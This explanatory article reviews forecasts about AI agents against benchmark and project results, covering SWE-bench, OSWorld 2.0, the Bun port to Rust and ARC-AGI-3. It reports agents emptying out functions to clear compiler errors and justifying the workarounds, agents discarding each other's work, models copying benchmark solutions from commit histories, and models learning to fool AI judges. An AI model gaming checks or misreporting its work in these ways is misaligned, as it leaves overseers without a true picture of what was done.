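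Patel's main reasons were slow feedback and scarce data. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and images take more computation to process than text. The internet supplied enormous amounts of text, but it holds no comparable record of people operating software. Patel added that even simple ideas take years to get working, citing the two years between GPT-4 and o1. He said he might be wrong if training on text already teaches a model how the parts of an interface fit together, if reinforcement learning needs less data than he thought, or if models can write millions of practice interfaces for themselves.

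Patel considered a harder version of the task and gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, so those don't contradict his forecast.

In October 2025, at the start of his interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy responded to industry claims that 2025 was the year of agents by saying it would be the decade of agents. By an agent he meant something a manager would hire in place of an employee or an intern. He said that current systems were not intelligent enough for this, could not remember what people told them and "can't do computer use". He described his ten-year estimate as an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

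Karpathy had experienced the problem of slow feedback himself in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned by trial and error, without an underlying language model, and almost never found a reward. He now thinks the attempt came far too early, because such an agent needs the knowledge a language model gets from pre-training.

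| Forecast | Made | Threshold | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 1 January 2025 | Agents far from reliable outside narrow uses; no number | End of 2025 |
| Patel, against Douglas and Bricken | 2 June 2025 | No agent that reliably does a person's taxes | End of 2026 |
| Patel, even odds | 2 June 2025 | An agent does a small business's taxes as well as a manager could in a week | 2028 (not yet due) |
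| Patel, even odds | 2 June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 (not yet due) |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | An agent that can replace an employee or intern | About 2035 (not yet due) |

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, suspected that Karpathy's threshold amounts to human-level general intelligence. If so, a decade is a less surprising estimate, but the forecast is not about agents in the ordinary sense. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) drew the same distinction that month, agreeing that agents able to replace people would not arrive in 2025 but saying that good coding agents already had.

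### SWE-bench and its withdrawal

*SWE-bench* (2023), the standard test of coding agents, collected 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before a human programmer dealt with it. The model has to change the code so that it passes two sets of tests the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the second checks that everything else still works. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

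Some SWE-bench problems were unfair to any solver. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. The rise from 2% to 81% somewhat overstates the models' progress, because the second figure comes from a cleaner set of tasks. Harnesses also improved over that period, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the rise came from training.

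Progress then seemed to slow, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test had reached a limit, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. In one of them, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it uses a different name.

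If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6% without cheating, so one at 80.9% could gain only 2.7 more points. A prediction that agents would stall at around 80% would then have appeared correct, but only because of bad tests.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores, because the problems and their solutions are public and end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field's gain over the previous six months.

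OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of some original solutions or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the human programmer's code exactly. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same.

### What the flaws in SWE-bench Pro leave standing

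OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with longer tasks in four programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI audited this test too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

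Most of the faults make a task too hard, because the tests require details that the instructions never mention or because the instructions are misleading. Others make it too easy, because the tests don't check the whole feature, so an incomplete solution passes. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That agrees fairly well with OpenAI's two estimates, which fall to 23% and 25% without the tasks whose main fault was weak tests.

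A score of 80.3% means the model solved 587 tasks. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the solved tasks were broken. At best, the model solved every sound task. At worst, it was credited with solving every broken task, and only the remaining successes were on sound ones.

| Best score | Tasks solved | Lowest possible share of sound tasks | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
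| 23.3% | 170 | 0% | 35% |
| 80.3%, eight months later | 587 | 70% | 100% |

Even under the assumptions least favourable to the agents, their success rate on sound tasks at least doubled, from 35% or less to 70% or more. The broken tasks make the final score nearly useless for comparing two good models, but they can't explain the rise. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so any broken tasks among the rest would widen these limits.

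The calculation doesn't protect against copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record all changes to the code, including later ones. Memorization seems to be a smaller problem in SWE-bench Pro than in the older test. When OpenAI checked for contamination in February, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete solution.

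Company scores also combine the effects of the model and its harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs every model on the public tasks in a uniform setup. A newer model's lead therefore can't come from a better harness, though it could still come from longer reasoning or prior exposure to the tasks.

### Working through the screen

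Early agents also scored low on tests of computer use, but these tests had human scores for comparison. In July 2023, Zhou and co-authors introduced WebArena, with 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Their best agent, based on GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people. OSWorld followed in April 2024 with 369 tasks in real desktop software, of which the best model completed about 12% and people about 72%.

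*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the original OSWorld. Each task starts from a saved copy of a computer, with certain files and windows open. The agent sees screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. When it stops or runs out of steps, a script checks the machine to determine whether the task succeeded.

OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026 with 108 workflows, longer than those in the original benchmark. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, close to the two hours Patel had in mind. The designers thought pass-or-fail scoring was too coarse for such long tasks, because an agent that does nothing gets the same score as one that misses only the last check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore gives credit for each checkpoint, with an average of 27.25 per task. Model judges decide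 11.53% of the total score, and scripts decide the rest.

The test has two scores. If task i earns a share sᵢ of its possible credit, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then

partial credit = 100 · Σ sᵢ / N

full completion = 100 · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get 96% partial credit but complete no tasks. For a tax return, most people would care only about whether the agent completed it.

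The best agent at launch fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that its largest model, with more than a trillion parameters, fully completed 21.2%, a gain of less than one task, and scored 53.3% with partial credit. On the tasks it didn't finish, the model earned about 41% of the credit on average, so it usually fell well short of the goal. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the typical failures as losing track of constraints, mishandling information found along the way, overlooking parts of the computer's state that aren't visible, and not verifying the result.

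More computation did not make the failed attempts succeed. *Qwen-CUA* reports that the smaller of its two models wrote about 245,000 tokens per task on average, but only 161,000 on the tasks where it earned any credit, so the attempts that earned none were much longer on average. The larger model wrote about 135,000 tokens per task and scored higher.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, at 72.6%, but that score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Working out how many tasks it finished would require knowing how far it got on the others.

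| Average credit on unfinished tasks | Full completion if partial credit is 72.6% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 61% |
| 41% (as for the largest Qwen model) | 54% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 9% |

Astra is clearly better than the Qwen model on the measure they share, but the 72.6% and 20.6% figures measure different things. Even scores of the same kind may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) tested 82 of the 108 tasks, in a release from 8 August, and counted a task that failed to start as a zero. *LongHorizon-Harness* used all 108, in a release from 24 June.

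The harness matters too. The test's designers mostly gave their agents only a mouse and keyboard, but *LongHorizon-Harness* adds a command line, which lets an agent search files and run scripts. A skilled person would do the same, but it turns part of the task back into the text-based work that language models are best at, so success with it is weaker evidence about Patel's claim.

### Porting Bun

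The best-documented long project by agents is the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Developers download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how agents rewrote its 535,496 lines between 3 and 14 May 2026. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes or handles the clean-up itself.

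Sumner has a stake in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5. But others can download the software and check much of what he says about it.

Before starting the translation, he spent three hours discussing with the model how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, and had it write the decisions down in a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

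The agents worked in loops in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner ran about 50 of these workflows over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once.

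Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the project began to set aside and discard each other's changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix, some removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

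The final stage relied on Bun's tests, which are written in a third language and so could check the new version without being changed. They make nearly 1.4 million checks on one system, and few projects have anything like them. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and the code passed every test on six kinds of computer before Sumner merged it. He says he did not skip or delete any tests.

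Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a line that updated data was inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the line ran during development but not in the released version. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching his own installation, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. This shows that the port is in everyday use, but not how much work people did to get it there.

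### What made the port possible

Sumner credits both the new model and the workflow feature in Claude Code, without which he would have had to write a harness himself. The port used 690 million tokens of output, 5.9 billion of new input and 72 billion of repeated input, which would have cost a customer about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year for the port.

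The evidence is most direct for the harness. When the agents overwrote each other's work or emptied out functions, Sumner changed their instructions but kept the same model, and the problems stopped. To test what training contributed, someone would have to run an older Claude model in the finished workflows with the same budget, and nobody has reported doing so. Sumner began the project to see whether the new model could do it, and at first he didn't expect it to work. This suggests he thought earlier models couldn't do it, but that is only an expert's guess.

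The port was also more like many short tasks than one might expect from its line count. Each agent dealt with a file, a group of compiler errors or a failing test, and started with little besides the guide, so none had to keep track of the whole translation for 11 days. This is close to Cotra's suggestion that most very long projects are collections of shorter ones. Sumner divided the work, and the old code served as an exact specification for every piece.

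In *The Horizon Gap*, a July 2026 survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that this is the usual situation. They use "horizon gap" to mean that models which handle single steps well still can't be relied on to complete long tasks, even inside a harness. They conclude that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. They describe agents that lose track of earlier decisions, drift away from the goal or call a half-finished job done. Sumner's agents made this last mistake when they emptied the functions.

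The survey gives a good overview of the field but is weak evidence of how much of the gap remains. One author sorted all the papers, largely by keyword rules, and the survey under-represents engineering inside companies that never becomes a paper, such as Bun. Chen, Wang and Qu themselves list how to divide credit between the model and the harness as an open problem.

The port counts against Marcus's claim that agents can't be reliable until hallucination is solved. Nobody had solved hallucination, and the model still wrote false and careless things, but reviewers, a compiler and more than a million checks caught most of the errors before they mattered. The claim held in part, because it still describes work in which nothing catches a false statement. In software, though, people have got dependable results from agents that make such errors. The broader claim that agents would stay weak at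 long software work has failed, although harnesses gave the agents a good deal of help.

### Outside programming

Early in 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the success of coding agents had not spread to other work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Marcus told him that the technology would never deliver what its makers promised. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected.

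Newport's case rests on anecdotes about products from 2025, and Zuckerberg's remark depends on what he had expected. The test results are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more on mostly software tasks. A month later, the best agent in the launch results for OSWorld 2.0 fully completed only a fifth of desktop workflows with a median length of 1.6 hours. The comparison is rough because a task with 27 checkpoints can fail at many points, but the difference is probably too large for scoring alone to explain.

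Patel's argument also predicts this difference. Programming has a huge body of text to learn from and automatic tests that give quick feedback, both of which he thought computer use lacked. But neither shortage is permanent. In an essay reproduced on the forum page *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he described a chain of companies building practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel. Checkpoints like those in OSWorld 2.0 could also give an agent in training partial rewards long before it finishes a task.

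Patel saw the practice environments as a sign of weakness, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. That is a fair point about how models learn, but it doesn't show that the method will fail. If developers can pay for enough practice on the software offices use, an agent might do taxes without learning the way a person does.

Published full-completion scores still support the claim that agents can't reliably finish long tasks through a screen, though Astra's partial credit suggests that this may soon change. Patel's bet against Douglas and Bricken runs until the end of 2026. A benchmark score alone won't settle it, because their example includes writing to strangers for invoices and sending a form to the tax authorities, which an agent can't undo by restoring a saved copy of the computer.

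## Unfamiliar games and interactive puzzles

François Chollet, a computer scientist, argued that trained models would fail at tasks where nothing they have read helps and they have to discover the rules as they go. In 2024 he co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In March 2026 it released a set of small video games without instructions. The best model scored 0.50% on them. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

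### Chollet's claim and how it changed

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet described a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. When prompted, the model fetches one and runs it. He called this "memorize, fetch, apply". He wrote that such a model can reach any level of skill at any task with the right training data, but "cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on the fly".

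His evidence was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

The same article, from December 2024, reported that OpenAI's o3 was an exception, scoring 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning until it found one that fitted, which in effect limited his claim to models that answer without such a search. But OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

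In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) made only the narrower claim that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". By March 2026 the claim had widened again to include reasoning models. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize argued that these models can automate a field only if the base model knows enough about it and a program can check the answers, so they "remain bound to task-specific training". Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models were lost in the new games because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval".

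None of these statements includes a prediction of how long models would keep failing. In February 2026 Chollet had written that he expected models to saturate the new benchmark in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it. His claim was about the mechanism, and it implies that a model should do badly in games unlike anything in its training.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

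ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then win a series of levels that build on one another. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private ones to test companies' models and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

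Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some ordinary people the first time they see it, though a typical person would not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, then

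level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for agents that beat the human figure. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% for the level. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, and the test stops an agent that reaches five times the human count.

Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores

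(1 + 2 + 3)/15 · (1/2)² = 10%

The human figure h is the median among only those people who completed the level, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

A score of 0.50% is about what an agent would get if it finished the easy opening level in four of the 55 games as efficiently as a person and completed no other levels.

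### From 0.50% to 62.7%

All scores in this table come from the semi-private games, run with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries a model's visible notes from one turn to the next but gives it no tools.

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

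The early failures looked much as Chollet had predicted. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. The models kept mistaking new games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

The agents also noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. In another, it won the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. It kept clicking on the second level, which required pushing objects.

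Two months later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder also reports that the model worked out equations for the reflections in one kind of puzzle, which the testers had not seen a model do.

The scores are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives that model's score as 1.5%, reports that the foundation had reworded its prompt to invite models to write notes for later turns. It did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. A better prompt might have raised the first scores somewhat. ARC Prize also had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting, while Astra scored 54.8% at "high" and 62.7% at "max".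 Neither difference in testing comes close to explaining a rise of more than a hundredfold.

Later results are harder to compare with these. ARC Prize's list of tested models gives 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.05% for Grok 4.7. It also gives 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches Astra's score in the second harness, so some of the other scores may come from such a harness too. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 5.5 has overtaken Astra under the standard conditions.

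### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two scores are unusually good evidence about what a harness contributes, because both come from the same model playing the same hidden games. The table gives all the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
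|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter harness adds two kinds of memory. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). It adds no hints or strategies for the games.

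OpenAI had found in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. This also casts some doubt on what the replays from May show, because a model that fails to build on its own discoveries may have a poor grasp of the game, or it may have lost the reasoning that led to them.

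Astra's gain is due to memory rather than a larger computation budget, because the adapter run cost less at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses. Memory adds 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low". A related cause may explain why Astra, oddly, did better with no private reasoning than with a little. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

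TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage had done so. Those figures differ in both model and harness. Changing one thing at a time gives a better account:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New model, standard harness (Sol to Astra) | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| New harness, same model (Astra at max) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
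| New harness, older model (Sol, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the new model. Sol scored 38.3% with the extra memory, while Astra scored 62.7% without it. OpenAI also changed the pre-training, and the two models may have used different amounts of computation, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning produced the 55-point gap between Sol and Astra.

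The size of the harness gap affects what we can conclude about training from a low score. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, but the standard harness removes it. A low score may therefore show only that the model can't cope without something it learned to rely on. Sol's 7.8% was partly a result of the test's design, so it doesn't show that training can't teach a model to explore.

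In July, ARC Prize told OpenAI that it tests under standard conditions, without any provider's special settings, to keep the comparison fair, The Decoder reports. Its early trials had also shown that scores obtained with harnesses can be misleading. Researchers had built some harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had in effect built their own understanding of certain games into the software. The Provider Adapter instead uses a general memory feature, which raised Astra's score to nearly 100% across 55 games that its designers had not seen. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

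Strands Agents, a vendor of agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% in the vendor's own harness, compared with 30.16% in the standard one. The higher score means little if it comes from the public games, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on those by replaying human moves.

### ARC Prize's refusal to call it AGI

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to around the time of this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

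ARC Prize called the result a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, they respond the same way every time, and each has a fixed, reachable goal. Most work outside a game has none of these properties.

The foundation also admitted that it had wrongly predicted an AI would still need far more exploration than a person to solve a game. In the adapter harness at "max", Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do.

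### Pokémon and Slay the Spire

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, commercial video games test whether an agent can keep going for days. Ajeya Cotra made two forecasts about these games in January 2026 and scored them in Planned Obsolescence that August. She is interested in games because they show whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours of play.

She gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The result would count only if the model had no special training for the game and its harness gave no more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon, a public experiment with Anthropic's models. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

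Cotra counted the forecast as fulfilled, which seems right, although she was guessing at how long a ten-year-old would need. She also compared computation, putting a child's brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a frontier model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ per token. On those figures, Fable would have had to process 2,500 tokens per second for all 50 hours to use as much computation as the child. But the figure for the brain is very uncertain, so her conclusion that Claude learned the game more efficiently is weaker than the comparison of hours.

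Her other forecast gave a 20% chance that an AI would win Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player does after 50 hours of practice. In the game, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. The AI could have the same amount of practice, but it could use only a generic harness, and its training data could not include guides to the game.

The published results fall well short of this. In one project, agents with a harness built specially for Slay the Spire won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at Ascension 2, two steps harder. Winning 0 of 21 runs is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 13%, but not with expert play. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten the first Slay the Spire, though Cotra understood its score to be far below the top human level. OpenAI also points to a demonstration in which Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which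 came out after the model's training data ends, but one win is too few to estimate a win rate. The forecast runs until the end of December 2026, and in August Cotra considered it unmet.

### What a high score could mean

An agent may do well in an unfamiliar game because it learns the rules while playing, because it already knows similar games, or because its developer trained it on many environments of the same kind. In the last case, much of Chollet's claim would still hold, since the agent would be applying what it had practised.

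The Pokémon results can't show whether a model learned by playing or relied on its training data, because people have written about those games for decades and the guides explain where to go next. Finishing one is good evidence of persistence and of a harness that keeps useful notes, but poor evidence of discovery. Sol's win in Slay the Spire 2 is better evidence of discovery. Cotra had chosen that game because there was less about it to memorise, though it shares a good deal with the first Slay the Spire.

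Knowledge of specific games does not explain Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results well. The hidden games are new, and in May their resemblance to old ones misled the models. The harness comparison is also evidence against this explanation. If Astra had already known the solutions, losing its earlier thoughts would have lowered its score somewhat, since even a player who knows the rules can forget a plan, but probably not by 80 points at the "low" setting. In its notes from the public games, Astra also recorded rules, positions and unfinished plans as it played. It was most likely finding out how the games worked.

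None of this can rule out training on similar environments. A developer could have a model generate thousands of small games without instructions and practise on them until exploring such games became routine. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's numbering of colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Astra used half as many actions as people who had never seen the game, which might reflect very good inference or long practice with that type of game.

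ARC Prize's safeguards are aimed mainly at leaks. Its testing policy forbids companies to keep the semi-private games, and the foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure. That gap is difficult to interpret at the moment because the policy describes the public games as the harder set, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private ones as much harder. Even a reliable check would detect only memorised games, not practice on games that companies made themselves.

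The testable version of Chollet's claim, that trained models would be unable to cope with games they had never seen, was wrong. Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games in ARC Prize's standard harness, above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Its separate, near-perfect score also depended on better memory from the harness, so that result can't be attributed to training alone. A weaker version of the claim, that models can adapt only within the kinds of task their developers trained them on, can't be tested yet. To test it, OpenAI would have to disclose whether Astra practised on similar games, or someone would have to build a new kind of puzzle and try it on models finished before anyone knew its format.

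## Open-ended work without a checkable answer

Another prediction is that trained agents will stall on projects whose goals and quality call for judgement, because reinforcement learning works where a program can check success. A program can recognise a winning position even in a game without instructions, but there is no such test for a logo, a research paper or a wedding, and two competent people may disagree about how good one is.

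Developers can pay people to grade open-ended tasks, but this is slow and expensive when each attempt is a week's work. They can also use another model as the judge, but the model in training may learn to fool it, as in the run that Karpathy recalled. The prediction therefore depends on whether skills learned from mathematics and code carry over to tasks that are harder to grade.

### A dated version of the claim

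Thane Ruthenis posted *A Bear Case* on the forum LessWrong on 5 March 2025. He predicted that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He thought longer reasoning and feedback from AI judges might help, but only by a fixed amount.

Ruthenis's explanation was that models can solve few problems other than those whose solutions resemble something in their training data. In his view, when a brainstorming session with a chatbot goes well, the user has done the crucial work of picking out the good ideas. A model on its own, he wrote, picks them no more often than chance. He argued that an agent on a long project has to make these choices itself, and that the project soon becomes too complex for the templates the agent has memorised.

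He said openly that he didn't know the timings, and few of his predictions include a number. Some can still be scored.

| Prediction | What happened by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Software agents break down in complex codebases, and larger models help little | Agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines into another language | Failed |
| Reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics | Failed in mathematics |
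| Trained models become reliable in some fixed environments and fail outside them | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games it had never seen, but may have practised on similar ones | Not yet testable |
| In the 2030s language models are useful tools, with no broad agents among them | The date lies ahead | Not yet testable |

Ruthenis had also dismissed harnesses as contrived and nearly useless, whereas Bun's translation depended on one. Bun's old code gave the agents an exact specification, so a defender of Ruthenis's view could say that they never had to decide what to build. A more recent example had no such specification. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system from an empty folder in eight days, coordinating more than 1,000 other agents. The system reportedly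 starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, windows and installer. It is harder to check whether the system is well designed than whether it starts up.

The mathematical results are harder to dispute. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that formal proof checkers had verified the proofs and counterexamples. Someone may still have picked questions that suited the models, but a checked proof can't be mere hype. Ruthenis had written that his other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. But mathematics is far from solved, and it is the field where checking is easiest, so these results provide little evidence for or against his central claim.

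Two of his forecasts can't be scored. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 but allowed that it might take years. He also expected each larger model, up to GPT-6, to bring a smaller improvement than the last. That forecast was only about gains from pre-training, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it used to pre-train the models that now have those names.

### Freelance projects

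For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. They include product designs, architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. Each project comes with a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

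For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The index therefore covers much of the work that, on Ruthenis's account, training should hardly improve.

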